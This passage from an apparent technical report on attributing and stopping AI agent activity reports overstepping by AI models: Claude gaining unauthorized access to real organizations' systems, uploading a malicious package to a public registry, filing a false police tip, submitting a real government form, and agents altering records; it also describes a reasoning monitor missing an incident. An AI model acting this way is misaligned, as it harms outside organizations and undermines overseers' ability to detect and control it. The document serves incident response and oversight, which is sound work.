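└─ posts an assignment  ───────→  └─ reads the assignment
                                     └─ sends a request to Hugging Face
```

Session B's tree correctly shows that B sent the request. B's transcript should also contain the text of the assignment, since B read it through a tool call. But without a link to session A, an engineer who starts from the request has no record of which session wrote the assignment or what that session had been asked to do.

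In a random sample of 30 agent runs, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Receiving an assignment also doesn't prove that an agent carried it out.

To record these links, the shared service would have to log which session wrote each message and which sessions read it. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for the service, so the credential alone couldn't identify which session wrote a message. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, before the messages that Wijk and colleagues studied, but that change didn't by itself give each session its own credential.

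Logging every reader would record too many links. If all 1,200 agents read one another's messages, there are about 1.4 million possible links from one agent to another, and most wouldn't help explain an action. An engineer would do better to start with messages addressed to a particular agent, especially assignments, and treat the rest as background.

The agents identified themselves in messages by names they chose, which are a poor substitute for session IDs. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" to be a phase of a project. They learned during their third period at OpenAI that it was an agent's name, and two agents used versions of it. The service could have prevented this confusion by adding a session ID to each message.

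The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts, although they describe those agents as often unreliable. Their data omitted a small fraction of the relevant activity, and the times in their graphs are reconstructed. Agents had altered some of the records, but Greenblatt (2026) reports no successful edit to the source of the transcripts.

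### Anthropic's search through its transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, as described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on July 23 and by the next day had identified three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, the earliest in April.

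The evaluation environments came from an outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the activity.

The review missed a batch of transcripts from sessions that also had internet access. According to Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents, the first scan relied on AI agents because there were many transcripts and Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly. Staff found the missing batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January 2026.

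Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. It worked in two stages:

1. A scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful but weak check, because a search that missed a third of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in five, and because Anthropic already knew what such an incident looked like when it searched.

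Searching transcripts can also miss what a script did while it ran. If refresh.py had read the supplier's web address from a file, the transcript might have contained no web address for the first stage to find.

The sources show that Anthropic had the transcripts but didn't identify these incidents in them for months, and that its first list of runs with possible internet access was incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped find the problem sooner.

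Staff would probably have produced a more complete list of affected runs if the partner's network had logged every outside connection with Anthropic's session ID. They could have taken the runs from the log instead of inferring them from 481 million transcripts. Anyone who checked the log in January would also have seen the misconfiguration. This is an inference that assumes the partner received the session IDs and kept the logs for at least seven months.

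Network records are also useful because they don't include the model's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic tested new monitors that read Claude's reasoning and found that they would have missed one of the incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. A log entry for an upload to the real registry wouldn't include that reasoning, although a reviewer would still have to decide that the upload was a problem.

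### The false police tip

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia Police Department a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to a Search Engine Journal article on Anthropic's October report, the model was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a tip form as though it were a person who remembered seeing someone near a street named on the page, and left the optional name and contact fields blank.

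According to the police department, Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days later. The department had flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to its Real-Time Crime Center, but called the delay unacceptable.

In this case a transcript recorded the action, so once somebody found the submission, nobody had to reconstruct a difficult chain of processes, keys and machines. Anthropic judged from the transcript that Claude seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The failure was in reviewing the record, which existed for more than two months before anyone acted on it.

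The police received the tip through an anonymous form, and nothing in its text connected it to Anthropic. If the request that submitted the form had carried an identifier for the company, the police could have asked Anthropic about it. But the department had treated the tip as spam, so it might not have investigated even then.

Lineage could still have reduced the number of transcripts reviewers had to read. An egress proxy can list every session that submitted a form to a real website, and a reviewer could start with submissions to police and other government sites. The same list would have helped with another case in the October report, in which an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. The proxy would have recorded the real site's address even if the model was treating the site as the practice copy. The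 sources provide no evidence on whether anyone would have read such a list before September.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from August 31, Anthropic announced that it had expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. After the October cases, it also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

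### Measuring the two delays separately

An operator can find out which kind of failure to expect before an incident happens. One way is to have a test session send a harmless but forbidden request to a server that the operator owns, without telling the people who review sessions. The operator then measures two times:

- **Time to notice:** from the request until a monitor or a reviewer reports it.
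- **Time to attribute:** from the moment an engineer receives only the server's log entry until the engineer names the session and the tool call.

If nobody reports the test request, adding identifiers to processes and credentials won't be enough to solve the problem. If a monitor reports it within minutes but the engineer needs two days to find the session, the operator should look for the link that took longest to trace. Requests made through a declared tool are the easiest to trace, so the test should include a request from a script that prints only "done" and another from a job that runs the next night.

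## Finding and stopping everything a session started

Suppose that the operator cancels session s-7f3a at 14:30 on the afternoon of the refresh, and the harness exits at once. Four things from refresh.py remain:

- The worker, process 4220, is still cleaning rows.
- The nightly script is in cron's table, due at 03:00.
- The cloud machine, i-0c5e8d21, is running.
- The temporary key, ASIA...K7Q2, is valid until 15:07 and can start more machines.

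Each of these leftovers needs a different stop action, and the order matters because some of them can create new work while the operator is deleting the old.

### Why ending the harness doesn't end its children

A kill signal to process 4100 reaches only that process, and its children keep running, as the worker did when refresh.py exited. The harness can clean up only by finding and stopping its children before it exits, and it can't do this if it crashes.

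Users of coding agents have reported such leftovers. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a thread on the Cursor editor's forum, an agent's test processes kept running after the editor closed and ran for 19 to 25 hours. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, calls this a known bug. In another thread, *1.7.11*, a user stopped the agent and saw "Cancelled", but the agent's script kept running. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) collects similar reports about OpenAI's Codex. One user counted 1,537 orphaned Node.js processes and 1,319 "zombie" Codex processes, which together used about 37 GB of memory. These reports concern particular versions, so they show that leftovers occur but not how often.

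Cancellation can also fail inside the harness. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, cancelled runs in five Python agent frameworks while a tool was working on a separate thread. In all five, the tool's action still took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. Khan used small fixed programs without a language model, so the fault lay in the frameworks. Asynchronous tools, which give Python regular chances to interrupt them, stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tried them. An operator usually doesn't know which kind of tool was running, so a "cancelled" status is only weak evidence that the tool stopped.

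### The stop action for each record

| Record | Stop action | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | Kill the group | Work that cron or another service started |
| Sandbox ID at the proxy | Close the sandbox's network path | Local processes and anything already outside |
| Source identity on a credential | Deny the credential's requests | Machines that already exist |
| Causal label on a script | Remove the scheduled job | A run that has already begun |
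| Resource tag | Delete the machines | Resources without the tag |

**Control groups.** The groups for the harness and for call-12 both sit below `/agents/s-7f3a`, so the operator can stop all of them with one command:

```
echo 1 > /sys/fs/cgroup/agents/s-7f3a/cgroup.kill
```

According to Heo's *Control Group v2* (2015), the Linux kernel's documentation of control groups, the kernel's group kill sends SIGKILL, a signal that programs can't catch or ignore, to every process in the group and its subgroups. It correctly handles processes that fork or move between groups during the kill. If the operator instead read the process IDs in `cgroup.procs` and killed them one by one, they could miss a child process started after they read the list. To check the result, the operator reads `cgroup.events`, where `populated` is 0 once the group and its subgroups contain no live process.

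Writing 1 to `cgroup.freeze` pauses the same processes. Freezing may take a moment, and `cgroup.events` also shows when it is complete. A frozen process can't start anything, but the operator can still inspect, resume or kill it.

The operator cuts the network path of sandbox sb-19 by telling the proxy to refuse its new requests and drop its open connections. This also stops code in the sandbox from using a raw credential that nobody knew it had. It doesn't affect i-0c5e8d21, which has its own connection, or cancel a request that the cloud provider has already accepted.

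**Issued credentials.** AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that a temporary credential remains valid until it expires and that nobody can revoke it. However, AWS checks the credential's permissions at every request, so the operator can add a rule that denies all of them:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {"aws:SourceIdentity": "s-7f3a"}
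  }
}
```

AWS's console also has a button called "Revoke active sessions", which is quicker to use but far less precise:

| | "Revoke active sessions" | Deny rule for the source identity |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses access | Everyone who is using the role | Only s-7f3a |
| Credentials issued later | Work again after about 30 seconds | Denied, if they carry the same source identity |
| Long-lived keys | Not affected | Not affected |

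AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that the button denies credentials issued before a certain time. If the broker is still issuing credentials to s-7f3a, the worker can get new ones. AWS also warns that users of the role may lose unsaved work, which is a real drawback if forty other sessions share the role.

If refresh.py used its credential to assume a second role, that role needs the deny rule too. The source identity carries over, so the rule can use the same condition. AWS describes doing this with service control policies, which a company can apply across its accounts.

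The machine's own credential has no source identity. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* lists another condition, `aws:userid`, which combines the role's ID with the role session name. For a machine, that name is the machine's ID, so the operator can deny i-0c5e8d21 without affecting other machines that have the same role. This works only for machines the operator knows about, but if each agent session has its own role, one rule on that role covers all the session's machines, including any the operator doesn't know about.

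A denied machine keeps computing and accruing charges. It just can't make any more successful requests to AWS with that credential.

**Scheduled jobs.** The operator can use the causal label to find nightly.sh and the crontab line that runs it. Removing the line prevents the 03:00 run. If the script is already running, the operator has to kill it separately, because it is in cron's control group.

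**Tagged machines.** The operator lists the machines tagged s-7f3a and deletes them. If a scaling group started them, the operator has to delete or disable the group first, or the group will replace each machine. The deny rule for s-7f3a doesn't stop those replacements, because AWS's scaling service uses its own permissions.

### A machine that appears after the listing

The obvious approach is to list the machines and delete them. At 14:30 it can go wrong like this:

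```
14:30:00   operator cancels s-7f3a, and the harness exits
14:30:05   operator lists machines tagged s-7f3a     → i-0c5e8d21
14:30:07   worker calls RunInstances                 → i-0e44a7b3
14:30:09   operator deletes i-0c5e8d21
```

Every command succeeded, but i-0e44a7b3 is still running. It has the right tag because the tagging policy required one, but it didn't exist when the operator made the list. A second listing would find it, though the worker could start a third machine right after that. The worker's key expires at 15:07:11, and AWS's library will then request another from the broker.

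A list of the session's machines is guaranteed to be complete only if it is made after nothing acting for the session can create more work. From then on, the operator's deletions can only make the list shorter. An earlier list will omit any machine that appears after it is made. In the failed attempt, the list was made at 14:30:05, but something acting for the session could still create work until at least 15:07:11.

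The last search therefore has to come after the operator has removed the session's power to create work. This gives the following order:

1. **Remove the power to create work.** Have the broker refuse s-7f3a, freeze its control group, close its network path, add the deny rules, and remove its scheduled jobs and scaling groups.
2. **Stop what runs.** Kill the control group and delete the machines found so far.
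3. **Search again.** Once the deny rules are in force, repeat the listing and delete anything new.

Freezing the control group before editing cron's table stops the worker from putting the line back.

The third step isn't a formality, because AWS says that policy changes can take a few minutes to take effect. Suppose that i-0c5e8d21 has a role that lets it start other machines:

```
14:30:00   broker refuses s-7f3a
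14:30:02   operator freezes the group and closes sb-19's network path
14:30:20   operator adds the deny rules
14:30:40   operator removes nightly.sh from cron's table
14:30:45   operator kills the group                  → populated 0
14:31:00   operator lists tagged machines            → i-0c5e8d21
14:31:02   i-0c5e8d21 calls RunInstances             → i-05d2c916
14:31:10   operator deletes i-0c5e8d21
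14:40:00   operator lists tagged machines            → i-05d2c916, deletes it
```

The new machine again appeared two seconds after a listing, but this time the operator wasn't relying on that listing. The rules were in force by 14:40, so i-05d2c916 couldn't start a successor.

The operator needs a way to tell when *B* has passed. One way is to obtain a test credential with the same source identity before the broker closes, then use it to repeat a harmless request until AWS refuses it. A refusal is good evidence but not proof, because a rule can reach one AWS region before another. For more certainty, the operator can search again after the last credential has expired. The broker's log gives the expiry times of the keys it issued, but if the script used one of those keys to assume a role, the credential for that role has its own expiry time.

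The order also depends on several assumptions:

- The deny rules and the closed network path cover every credential that the session could use. A long-lived key that the script copied to a machine elsewhere would escape both.
- Everything the session created has its tag, or at least a log entry that leads back to it.
- The provider's listing is up to date. A new machine can take a moment to appear.
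- No outside service is holding a request from the session, such as a build waiting in a code-hosting site's queue.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, warns that the first step, freezing the agent, can trigger a program set to start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The operator has to disable that task first. If the waiting program is in the session's own control group, freezing stops it along with the agent. If it is elsewhere, the operator needs a record of it.

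Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose much the same order. Their protocol stops anyone from issuing new authority, places a barrier at each service that accepts work, and only then starts its search. They tested it on scheduled work that arrived after the stop. The work got through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only stopped new authority. The barriers blocked it in four other runs, including one with a restart and one with a stale process. The tests didn't use a real cloud provider, so they support the logic of the order more than its reliability in practice.

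Zhu and Wang's protocol can also return "indeterminate" if a service supplies no usable evidence, and no timeout turns this into success. An operator should treat s-7f3a the same way. If the supplier's AWS account is the only place that the company can't search, the operator should report that everything else has stopped but that it's unknown whether anything is still running in that account.

### Destroying the sandbox instead

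An operator could avoid most of this work by giving each session its own sandbox and destroying it afterwards. This requires no process tree or labels, and it also stops processes that the recorder missed. If cron ran inside the sandbox, destroying it also removes the nightly script.

For local work this is the better method, and it has official support. In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for incidents in training and testing advanced AI. They recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

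But i-0c5e8d21 is outside the sandbox, so destroying sb-19 leaves it running. The same practices, as Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* summarizes them, also include disabling credentials the agent may have used and looking for anything it left behind to regain access. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop raised a similar concern, that isolating one host may not contain an agent that can reach several tools and services.

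The effect of destroying the sandbox therefore depends on what it could reach. If it had no network and no credentials, destroying it stops nearly everything the session started. If refresh.py could start machines, the operator still needs the tags and the deny rule. A company could extend this approach by giving each session its own cloud account or project and emptying it afterwards, which would also remove resources that can't be tagged.

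Destroying the sandbox immediately also destroys evidence. The agencies advise preserving environments as far as an investigation requires, so the operator should first save a copy of the disk and, if possible, of the frozen processes' memory.

### Shared services and unfinished work

The session that started a machine may not be the only one using it. If i-0c5e8d21 also runs a price-lookup service that session s-9c10 depends on, deleting everything tagged s-7f3a would break s-9c10's work.

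Zhu and Wang discuss a worker that two parties, A and B, have each authorized. Deleting the worker when A's authority ends would stop B's valid work, but leaving it alone could let it finish a job A had already queued. They would close off A's jobs and let the worker continue only under B's authority, after checking that B's authority is sufficient by itself.

*VERA* (2026) gives a rule for deciding who should lose access when somebody withdraws one delegation. Let *G* be the graph of who has delegated to whom, and *e* the withdrawn link:

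```
agents that lose access = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

This means every agent that had authority before the link was withdrawn, except those that still have it by another route. If both sessions had authorized the lookup service, withdrawing s-7f3a's link would leave the service running. Applying the rule requires a record of both links, but the machine's tag contains only the first.

An operator without such records has to stop either too much or too little. Lu notes that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks. For example, if a session shares the data team's raw key, the only way to cut it off is to disable the key, which also cuts off the six people who use it.

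Stopping the right process can still do damage if it is halfway through a task. SIGKILL gives the worker no chance to finish writing clean.csv, and a denied credential could stop the cloud machine after it had replaced three of five files. If the session is only unwanted, the operator can block new work, let the worker finish its current file and then kill it. If the session is attacking something, the operator should kill it at once, because a damaged file is the smaller loss. Freezing the process first gives the operator time to decide, although a remote server may close its connection while it is frozen.

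For a service that must not stop, Lu recommends that a trusted replacement take over before the agent shuts down. Lu also points out that a shutdown can't necessarily undo effects outside the operator's systems. If refresh.py had already sent an order to a supplier, the operator would have to contact the supplier to cancel it.
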